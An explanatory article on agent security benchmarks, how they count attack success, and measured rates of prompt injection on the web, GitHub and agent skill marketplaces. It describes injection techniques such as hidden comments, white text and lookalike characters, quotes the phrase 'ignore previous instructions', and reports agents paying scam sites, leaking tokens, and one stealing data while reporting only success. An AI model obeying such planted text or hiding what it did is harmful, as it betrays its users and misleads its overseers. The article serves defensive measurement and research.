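# Agent benchmarks and the real frequency of hostile content

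## What does a benchmark measure when it plants hostile text in an agent's path?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell or an email client. People use agents to sort bug reports, answer mail, compare products and write software, and much of that work involves reading text written by strangers, who occasionally try to misdirect the agent. Researchers test how well agents resist such attempts with security benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with attacks planted in them. Most of these benchmarks put an attack in every security test. Attacks are much rarer in ordinary content. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found instructions aimed at AI systems on about eight web pages per million, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) counted one hidden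 attack in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Applying a benchmark score to ordinary content therefore requires knowing exactly what the score counts.

### How outside text reaches the model

Agents, which run on large language models (LLMs), are typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may look up documents in a database and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, naming a tool and its parameters, and ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back into the model's context, the running text it works from, and the loop starts again.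 After twenty tool calls, the context holds twenty batches of outside text in the same stream as the user's request.

Older software keeps commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the query and the customer's name separately, so that no name can run as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no such separation. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. His example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

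Hostile text planted in an agent's path is an indirect prompt injection, which means instructions placed in content the agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent is likely to fetch it.

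Developers use markers to separate the user's text from tool output, and a model is supposed to follow instructions only in the user's text and treat tool output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep the two separate internally. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the labels' effects. When text labeled as tool output sounded like a user, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate ranged from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

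### One test case from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark designer builds a mock software project with an issue tracker, a public list of bug reports on which anyone can comment. The user asks the agent to find which version introduced a login crash and post a one-line summary. The tracker holds forty harmless issues and comments, which include the answer, version 2.4. The mock computer also holds an access token, a string that works like a password. So far this is an ordinary test of capability.

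To make it a security test, the designer gives an imaginary attacker the goal of getting the token published, then adds one more comment to the tracker. The comment opens with a plausible remark about the crash, then poses as the project's owner and tells the agent to include the token in its summary so that the owner can verify it. This comment is the payload, the text that carries the attack. Real payloads can be more elaborate. Nakibly and Babo describe a July 2026 bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project that looked routine on the page. Its raw text contained an invisible comment that addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and told it to copy out an access token.

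The agent starts by searching the tracker for "login" and gets six results. It opens three of them, and the third contains the planted comment. From here the agent may ignore the comment or comply with it, and in either case it posts a summary and stops. Two short programs then inspect the final state of the mock project:

- The utility check looks for "2.4" in the posted summary.
- The security check looks for the token in anything public.

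Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used benchmark on this plan. They chose fixed programs over a second language model as judge because a payload that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built on the same design. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the "hijacking scenario", one user task paired with one injection task, as the basic unit of evaluation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further control in AgentDojo, which lets researchers give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot publish a token even when its user asks, its failure to publish one for an attacker is not evidence that it resisted the attack.

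The two checks are independent, so a run can pass both, either one, or neither. A correct summary with the token in it is the awkward case, because the user sees a finished job. In tests of frontier models, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recorded a single successful attack, in which the agent stole the data and reported only that the user's task had succeeded. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why a benchmark needs the second check.

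### Exposure and the four rates

Suppose the designer runs the case 200 times, 100 without the planted comment and 100 with it. In the clean runs, the agent names the right version 90 times. In the runs with the comment, the agent opens the comment in 80 and finishes the other 20 without seeing it. It publishes the token in 8 of these 100 runs and names the right version in 75. It does both in 5 runs.

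Exposure means that hostile content enters the agent's context during a task. It happened in 80 runs, and it distinguishes two rates that are easy to confuse.

| Rate | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean utility | Completed user tasks, among runs with no attack present | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Utility under attack | Completed user tasks, among runs with an attack present | 75 of 100 (75%) |
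| Attack success rate | Runs in which the attacker reaches the goal, among exposed runs | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Overall compromise rate | Runs in which the attacker reaches the goal, among all runs | 8 of 200 (4%) |

The attack success rate measures how this agent responds to this payload. The overall compromise rate also depends on how many clean runs the designer includes. It equals the share of runs in which the agent is exposed to the payload multiplied by the attack success rate, here 40% times 10%, or 4%. With 900 clean runs instead of 100, the same agent behaving the same way would have an overall compromise rate of 0.8%.

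Published figures do not all use these denominators. AgentDojo divides by every test that contains an attack, whether or not the agent opened the payload, which would give 8% here. The difference is usually small, because Debenedetti and colleagues place payloads where the task requires the agent to look. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) calculates attack success rate as the product of "reachability" (the agent opens the planted file) and "compliance" (having opened it, the agent runs the planted command), which are 80% and 10% in the example. For attacks through an agent's stored memory, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) multiplies the rates at which the false memory is written, the agent later retrieves it, and the agent then uses it. *WebTrap* (2026) instead places its first injection on the page that tasks visit most, and states that its attack metrics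 leave out the probability of encountering it. These choices are all reasonable, but they mean that two papers can report different "attack success" rates for the same agent only because they count differently.

A benchmark's results can be badly wrong if it doesn't check whether the planted text reached the model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* traces a reported attack success rate of 62.8% for one small model largely to payloads that never reached the model and to faulty scoring. In a corrected test, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. Even when an agent engages with planted content, the attack can still fail. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of tests, but the attacker's goal was achieved in only 17.1%, since an agent can begin to follow an attack and then stop.

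*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models, so the invented agent is slightly more vulnerable than the worst of them.

The utility figures matter because an agent that refuses every task has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Recent benchmarks such as *INFUSE* (2026), which compares clean and attacked runs for 18 models, therefore report the two kinds of utility side by side. Definitions of utility also vary between papers. AgentDojo's utility under attack counts only tasks that the agent completes without adversarial side effects, so it would exclude the five runs with a correct summary and a leaked token, and the figure would fall to 70%. *Learning to Inject* (2026) counts those five runs as utility preserved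 in order to identify covert attacks.

### Two ways of being rare

The base rate is the share of items, or of tasks, that contain hostile content in ordinary use. An item is the unit being counted, such as a page, an email, or a comment. The per-item and per-task rates can differ widely. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the hostile ones are scattered evenly, and an agent reads 50 emails per task, then the agent reads a hostile email in about one task in 200.

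A benchmark's designer chooses two seeding ratios. The run seeding ratio is the share of test runs that contain an attack, and the item seeding ratio is the share of items that are hostile within an attacked run. Two suites of 100 runs each can have very different ratios. In the first suite, every run gives the agent an inbox of 50 emails, one of them hostile, so the run ratio is 100% and the item ratio is 2%. In the second, 98 runs are clean, and in each of the other two the agent gets five search results, four of them hostile, so the run ratio is 2% and the item ratio is 80%.

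Each suite is arguably realistic in one respect. The inbox suite places its attack among harmless emails, as in a real inbox, though the attack's 2% share is still some 2,500 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. Every run also contains an attack, so a defense that is always suspicious loses nothing on the security score. In the search suite, few runs contain an attack, but in those runs hostile text makes up nearly everything the agent reads, as if someone had flooded the results for that query. Only two runs are attacked, far too few to estimate an attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, gives the model only one piece of data, the attack itself, so 100% of the items are hostile.

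### Instructions, false evidence and code

So far the hostile comment has contained instructions, but hostile content includes anything planted to make an agent act against the interests of the person or project it serves. Wording alone doesn't determine whether text is hostile. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, as Nakibly and Babo note, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it.

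An attacker could plant false evidence about the login crash, such as a forged error log showing that it began in version 3.1. The agent, reasoning properly from what it read, would then report 3.1. The log contains no instructions, so defenses built for planted commands may do little here. The two checks also become one, because the wrong answer is the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues tested defenses on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, by now an old and small model. The strongest defenses nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorized tool, but they barely helped against fabricated facts that sent the agent down the wrong branch of a decision. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise compares spotting a well-developed attack to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

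The attacker could instead post a malicious script, presented as a way to reproduce the crash, that sends the token away when run. The agent runs it as part of the user's task without knowing it is malicious, and the harm happens in the shell. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, treats planted knowledge, instruction text in add-ons and executable add-on scripts as separate routes of attack.

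Each of these has its own base rate, and a count of one is a poor way to estimate the others. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers. Neither search would have found the forged log or the poisoned script, which were both posted in plain view.

### From the test to ordinary use

Benchmark designers rarely vary how common attacks are. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that flags compromised agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share to test its effect.

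The invented agent's 10% attack success rate comes from runs that all contain an attack. Suppose its users meet a hostile comment in only one task out of 100,000. Its overall compromise rate would then be one in a million, and its everyday value would depend almost entirely on clean utility. But an attacker who knows that a project's agent reads every new issue can open a hostile one at any time, and that agent is then certain to read it.

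## How often is ordinary web content hostile to agents?

The invented agent above met a hostile comment in one task out of 100,000. That figure isn't based on measurement, but some measurements exist for the web. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes monthly archives of two to three billion web pages, and several teams have searched them for text that tries to take control of an AI reader. The study by Khodayari and colleagues is the most useful for estimating a base rate because it gives both the number of instances found and the number of pages searched.

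### Counting injections in 1.2 billion pages

The team processed about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion unique addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a named server, such as blog.example.com). Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected known attack wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in alternative verbs, targets and identities, which produced 3,963 phrases.

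The search returned 27,860 matches, and more than half were false alarms, because tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as the attacks. Two reviewers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position, labeled whole groups where they could, and read the remaining matches individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader rather than a quotation or explanation. They did not apply this check to matches in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information a server sends with a page, because they assumed that nobody would put such a phrase there by accident.

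That left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Of the 1.2 billion pages, about 8 per million (one in 124,000) contained a confirmed injection, as did about 11 hosts per million.

The paper also gives a larger total of 15,387 injections, which should not be divided by 1.2 billion. The extra 3,312 come from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which Khodayari and colleagues queried for pages that matched their phrases. These results don't include the clean pages needed to calculate a rate. Including them would raise the page rate only from 8 to 10 per million, but it would inflate the host rate sevenfold, because the number of affected hosts would rise from 285 to 2,042.

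Even the correct page rate is an average, and injections are spread very unevenly across the web. Most of them are copies of one another, and 54 templates account for 95% of the combined dataset. Five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each, yet they cover up to 3,368 of the dataset's 11,722 pages. A single large site could therefore change the apparent base rate noticeably by editing its page footer.

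In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections, and contributors such as people posting job advertisements wrote 18%. Visitors' comments and forum posts accounted for 220 injections on 127 pages, or one page in about nine million. The typical benchmark attack, in which a stranger plants a comment on someone else's page, made up a small share of the injections found.

### What the planted text asks for

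Khodayari and colleagues counted any text meant to override an AI reader's instructions, whatever the motive. They pooled the texts from all three sources and sorted them by purpose, allowing several labels per text. For example, a copyright notice that also contains a demand for random numbers can count as both data protection and disruption.

| Purpose | Typical request | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
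| Disruption | Output random numbers or repeat a word endlessly | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Data protection | Do not train on this text or reuse these personal details | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Bot detection | Include a code word that reveals an AI wrote the reply | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | Drop earlier instructions and do something else | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promotion | Recommend this product or cite this page as the authority | 1,521 | 1,257 |
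| Data theft | Reveal the system prompt or send secret keys | 13 | 10 |

Much of this comes from a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages. The disruptive and protective text mainly targets crawlers and scrapers, while most of the promotional text targets AI search and summarization tools. Job candidates account for 48 of the promotional injections, such as an instruction to rate the applicant "Best Candidate Ever".

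Only some of this text is hostile to the agent's user. The hostile text includes promotion, because a user who asks for a fair comparison gets an advertisement. It also includes data theft and 157 injections in the disruption group that contain destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Together these cover at most 1,408 pages. The counts by purpose don't separate out Common Crawl pages, but even if all of these pages came from Common Crawl, the rate would be 1.2 per million.

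The rate is much lower still for the attacks that security teams worry about most. Destructive commands and data theft appear on at most 151 pages, or one in eight million. Data theft alone appears on ten pages, or one in 120 million, and nine of the 13 attempts target only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

The disruptive text is harder to classify. An order to print "cabbage" five million times spoils the user's summary if the model follows it, although the user would notice at once. Counting all disruption as hostile raises the upper bound back to 7 pages per million. The base rate changes by a factor of more than 50 depending on which harms are counted, so the figure of 8 per million is the wrong one for an evaluator who wants to know about leaked passwords.

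### Which of it reaches a model

About half of the pooled injections (7,887) are in HTTP headers, and nearly all the others are in the body of the response. In total, 87% are invisible to a person looking at the page. Some of these are in headers, code comments or structured data, the machine-readable descriptions that sites write for search engines. Others are in the page itself, but in tiny type, in white letters on a white background or behind another element. Only 236 of the 4,608 injections placed in ordinary page elements were visible when the team loaded the pages in a browser.

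Text that a person can't see may still reach an agent, depending on how the agent's tools prepare the page. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it, each in a different way. His text extractor dropped the code comment and the image description. The other four instructions, including those in white text and a one-pixel element, reached the model as ordinary page text.

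Headers are not part of the page text, so an agent reads them only if its tool passes them along. Of the 12,075 Common Crawl injections, 5,408 were in headers, so an agent that receives only page content faces at most 5.6 injections per million pages, compared with 10 for an agent that receives everything.

Khodayari and colleagues also found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains, with cases concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million. Rates were elevated even on some popular sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone providers, while banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates. An agent that compares prices or looks for jobs may therefore encounter more of this text than one that books flights, though the rate per task also depends on how many pages the agent opens and how it finds them.

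To see how long injections last, the team looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they could retrieve, 93% of those from three months earlier contained an injection, as did 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections are highly durable, but the test covers only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it misses injections removed before then. Their browser check in January 2026 partly measures later removals. By then, 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were missing, either because someone had changed the page or because the site served different content to an automated browser.

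### What models did with real injections

The same team ran 5,200 trials to test whether the injections they had found work. They drew 100 distinct injections, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary each time, and read every response. The models ranged from one with under a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed.

Models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference:

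| Page format | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, with tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think that markup helps because it shows the model that a passage is hidden. Plain text removes that clue, and small models given plain text followed 8% of the injections. The researchers warn that the HTML and raw figures are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. That can't account for much of the gap, since leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%. However, the small models, which were the most susceptible, were also the most sensitive to long pages.

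Noticing an injection and resisting it were separate abilities. The two closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs, and the small models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model recognized the injection but still obeyed it, in one case by switching to German.

These percentages come from models that wrote summaries and had no tools, so they are not attack success rates for agents. The authors say that other tasks or longer workflows could be more or less susceptible. The sampling gave every distinct injection equal weight, so a line found on thousands of pages counted the same as one found once. Only the raw format includes headers, so an injection in a header could not have reached a model in the other three formats.

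### Other scans

In April 2026 Google published its own search of Common Crawl. Its team searched for popular attack phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that streams endless text. The team saw few attempts at data theft, and the example they published was a website author's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. The team found little sign of the advanced techniques security researchers had published in 2025.

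The number of malicious pages Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Tripling the ceiling of 1.2 hostile pages per million would still give fewer than four per million.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a newer scan for the security company Signals Corps, examined only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 archive. It found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites. Nearly all of these headers pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Andrews also tested Claude models running as coding agents. They ignored her test headers by default, but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the prompt told them to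 follow the site's directions.

Many sites now also publish a file named llms.txt, which describes the site to AI readers. An agent has good reason to trust such a file, so it would be an obvious place for an attack. Andrews's company checked the file on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* counts 587,302 such files with readable text in one 2026 crawl, and Search Engine Journal reports that ten files matched Common Crawl's strictest test for injection.

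A file can endanger an agent without containing any hostile instruction. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of llms.txt and similar files on the sites of defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of 8,265 files, 120 pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put harmless test packages there, and within an hour a machine had run one. These files were presumably honest mistakes, so they don't count as hostile content. But anyone could have registered the names and supplied malicious code, and searching the files for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would not have revealed the danger.

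### What security firms have seen

Security companies have documented individual attacks that are more malicious than the average find in Common Crawl. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that the team first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. It also found pages designed to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal.

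Unit 42 reports percentages but no totals, so its data can't provide a base rate. Its mix of attacks also differs from that in the broader scan. Data destruction made up 14% of the intents Unit 42 recorded, while destructive commands were about 1% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' pooled dataset. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 38%, but Khodayari and colleagues found that almost all injections were hidden. A security company's monitoring probably leans toward sites that are suspicious for other reasons, which would explain some of the difference.

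Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten live examples found by the security firm Forcepoint. They include a request for an API key (a password for software), a command to delete a directory and the same $5,000 PayPal page that Unit 42 had reported. Because the firms' lists overlap, adding them would count some sites twice. Some entries are also not clearly attacks. One page contains a claim that the copyright owner forbids AI answers and a request for a poem about corn, and another contains instructions to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows".

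Sewani takes the reuse of wording across several sites as a sign of organized tooling. That is possible, but pranksters and annoyed bloggers copy one another too. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse in a much larger sample and say their data does not show coordination.

The most worrying evidence about exposure is a fake documentation site for a Python package, described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Hidden text on the site told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license. The operators had stuffed the page with keywords to raise its ranking in searches for the package. Ten code repositories linked to similar sites, including the running-shoe page from Unit 42's list. In a sandbox with payment tools and no spending limit, 4 of 26 models made the payment.

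A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for AI readers to rank it first. No model accepted the fake when the real DeBank page was also supplied. Without the real page, one model judged the fake trustworthy when it was supplied alongside other web sources, and another did when it was supplied alone.

A rate per million pages counts every page equally, however many agents read it. An agent that searches for an obscure package reads whatever ranks highest, so one hostile page that ranks high can reach every agent that runs that search. Attackers can therefore increase the number of exposures without changing the share of hostile pages.

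### Why the counts are lower bounds

The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues both started with known phrases, which affected what they found. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the reader's task outright, as expected given that many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions". Both scans would have missed most polite requests, as well as the forged log and the poisoned script in the earlier example.

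The scans would also miss carefully disguised attacks. The military-glasses page spelled words with lookalike letters from other alphabets, inserted invisible characters, encoded some instructions and assembled others only after the page had loaded. It also repeated its commands in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, while the scans' phrase lists were in English. Attackers who stand to make money have more reason to disguise their instructions than bloggers playing pranks, so the scans have probably missed a larger share of the serious attacks than of the pranks.

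Common Crawl's archive omits pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most major social networks, and Google set social media aside for a separate study. The archive also lacks private email. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, showed in a laboratory that hidden text in an email can take over an unprotected summarizer. The test used planted emails, so it doesn't measure how common such emails are in real inboxes. The scans also miss text inside images, which an agent that works from screenshots would read.

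A site can also show agents different content from what it shows a crawler, which Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Such a server could show an attack only to one company's agent, and the attack would not appear in the archive.

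Other errors inflate the count. The main source is pages that only discuss injection, and without validation the Common Crawl total would have been 2.3 times as high. Unit 42's own article, for example, opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a phrase search would match that page much as it would match an attack. The unreviewed header matches may also include a few false positives.

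The omissions probably matter more, but nobody has measured how much more. If the phrase search caught only one in ten of the pages that are hostile to users, the ceiling would rise from 1.2 per million to 12 per million, or about one page in 85,000. If it caught only one in a hundred, the ceiling would be about one page in 8,500.

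## How often is repository and add-on content hostile?

Phrase searches work even less well on GitHub than on the open web, because so many people there write about prompt injection. For their census, Nakibly and Babo tested one by searching a month of issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments for 3,721 attack phrases. After they removed text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. These included 53 matches on ordinary English such as "new instructions", 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of software that detects or cleans hostile input. Like the web scans, the search would have missed attacks that were worded differently.

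### Searching for hidden text

Nakibly and Babo therefore looked for hidden text, whatever its wording. Anyone who writes an issue can hide a passage by marking it as an HTML comment. The passage doesn't appear on the page that the project's maintainers see, but it stays in the raw text, which most agents receive.

Two thirds of the material, 95.1 million items, comes from a complete crawl of the public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. The other 47.6 million items come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. They include comments and date back to August 2025. The archive is patchy, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issue volume the crawl recorded.

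| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, minus routine machine markers | 4,902,477 |
| After screening by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| After a second look by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| After the template check | 5,251 |
| After manual review | 2,281 |

The researchers told the fast model to flag anything doubtful. They also gave the stronger model the repository's name, which can reveal a security lab, and a list of known kinds of false alarm. The template check addressed a problem specific to code-hosting sites. Many projects provide a form for new issues and pull requests, with guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies the form into every new item. One notice to AI agents can therefore appear in hundreds of items posted by people who didn't write it. The researchers compared the hidden passages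 with every version of the projects' templates since August 2025 and found that 60% of the remaining items contained only hidden text from a template.

People then read all 5,251 remaining items, along with the surrounding repository. Their review changed the attack count more than any other figure. The stronger model had labeled 1,019 items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed on only 32. They found 11 more among items the model had put in a milder category. Without the reviewers, the published attack rate would have been about 24 times as high.

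The final 2,281 finds amount to 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with 13 per million pages for the open web, which includes injections found outside Common Crawl. Without those, the web rate is about 10 per million pages, which is still close to 16.

### Four uses of hidden text

The census counts hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn someone else's agent against them, whoever wrote it. Under this rule, a project owner who hides instructions for visitors' agents can be an attacker, but one who plants an injection to test their own agent is not. The reviewers excluded 11 declared tests that could do no harm. They kept texts that claimed to be tests but asked an agent to run commands, since a real attacker could make the same claim.

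| Use | Finds | Share | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | 67% | Let a project's own agents claim tasks and pass on work |
| Content override | 374 | 16% | Set the language or format of an AI reviewer's comments |
| Defensive text | 345 | 15% | Keep agents out of the part of a form that a person must fill in |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | Steal secrets, misuse the agent or falsify its verdict |

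Orchestration is the largest category because some projects now run several agents at once, and the agents need to record who is doing what. They do this in the issue thread, using hidden comments that people don't have to see. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim to a task, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the task. Agents that work this way leave many hidden comments, and five projects account for 56% of the category. Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of it.

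These markers are harmless in themselves, but anyone who can comment can type one. In the census, 47 markers from ten projects record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the software that reads these markers checks who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real marker.

Much of the AI-directed text in repositories is also in plain view. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and found that 26.3% had a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells coding agents how to work on the project. Nearly all of these files contain at least one rule. A detector that treats any instruction to an AI as suspicious would therefore often flag ordinary repositories.

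### The attacks themselves

The 43 attacks in issues and pull requests amount to one per 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, such as the access tokens in the agent's working environment. Another 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, such as promoting the attacker's repositories or adding a hidden advantage for one player to a game's code. The remaining eight tried to falsify the agent's verdict, typically so that an issue would pass a check meant to keep out untrusted reports.

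The attackers chose their targets with some care. In 24 cases the text addressed a particular agent that the project runs, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine attacks named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration first. Repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic received 19 of the 43 attacks. The average of one in 3.3 million is therefore too low for a well-known project with a public issue-sorting agent, and too high for the many small projects that face almost no attacks.

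With so few cases, a single person can shift the rate. One account filed 11 of the attacks on one day, all in its own repositories, as bait for any agent that came to work there. Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so researchers may have written some of them. Leaving out both groups gives one attack in 5.5 million items. Undercounting is probably a bigger problem, because the census omits injections in visible text, code and commit messages, and manual review could not recover attacks that the two models had missed.

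A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page of the repository, and visitors' agents read it. Among the two million most-starred repositories, 107 had hidden AI-directed text in the README, and four of those contained attacks. Only two of the attacks were distinct, and each had a second copy in a renamed repository. One was an instruction to buy a digital token, and the other was an instruction to run a long download and training job without asking the user.

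Nakibly and Babo also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026 and found no attacks. They take this as a sign that attackers don't operate in obscure new repositories. The sample is too small to support that, because at the rate for popular repositories, two per million, 250,000 READMEs would contain only 0.5 attacks on average.

### Growth and persistence

In the complete crawl, hidden AI-directed text rose from 7.0 finds per million items in June 2026 to 15.4 in September. Nearly all of the increase came from orchestration, which rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. The other three uses together were 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, although a burst of defensive text and content override raised them to about 11 in August. The crawl shows no sign that attacks are becoming more common. It found 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September,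 and the June figure includes the 11 bait issues.

Most old attacks stay online, however. When the researchers checked again in November, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged. The attacker had deleted seven bait issues, and only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Maintainers often close hostile issues, but any agent that later searches the tracker can still read the text.

### Would the attacks have worked?

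Nakibly and Babo replayed each attack offline against five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four mock tools, which recorded its requests without executing them. Each model also received a copy of the item without the hidden comment. An action counted as compliance only if the model took it with the comment but not without it.

Four of the five models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra) never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. These included half of the attempts to falsify a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight failures involved agents that sort issues, which is discouraging because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that has to run on every new issue.

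In some runs, Opus resisted the attack but did not complete the task. It returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, compared with six after the hidden comment was removed. This may not matter much for an agent that sorts issues, since the unsorted issue is the attacker's own.

The replay allowed each model only one response, so it tested only the first step of longer attacks. Its prompts also only approximated those of the real projects. If the 43 attacks are treated as a random sample, a model that resisted all of them could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. Removing HTML comments stopped every attack but would also break the projects' own markers. The researchers recommend removing hidden text only when outsiders wrote it.

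### Agent skills

A skill is an add-on that an agent is supposed to obey, unlike an issue comment, which it is supposed to treat as information. The skill is a folder with plain-language instructions in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts. The agent loads it when a task matches the skill's description. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have adopted it. The major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. On many systems the scripts run with the user's privileges, so a malicious skill can do whatever the user can.

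The measured rate of hostile content is thousands of times higher for skills than for GitHub issues. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The security company judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. Most posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video downloaders, and their documentation included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was password-stealing malware.

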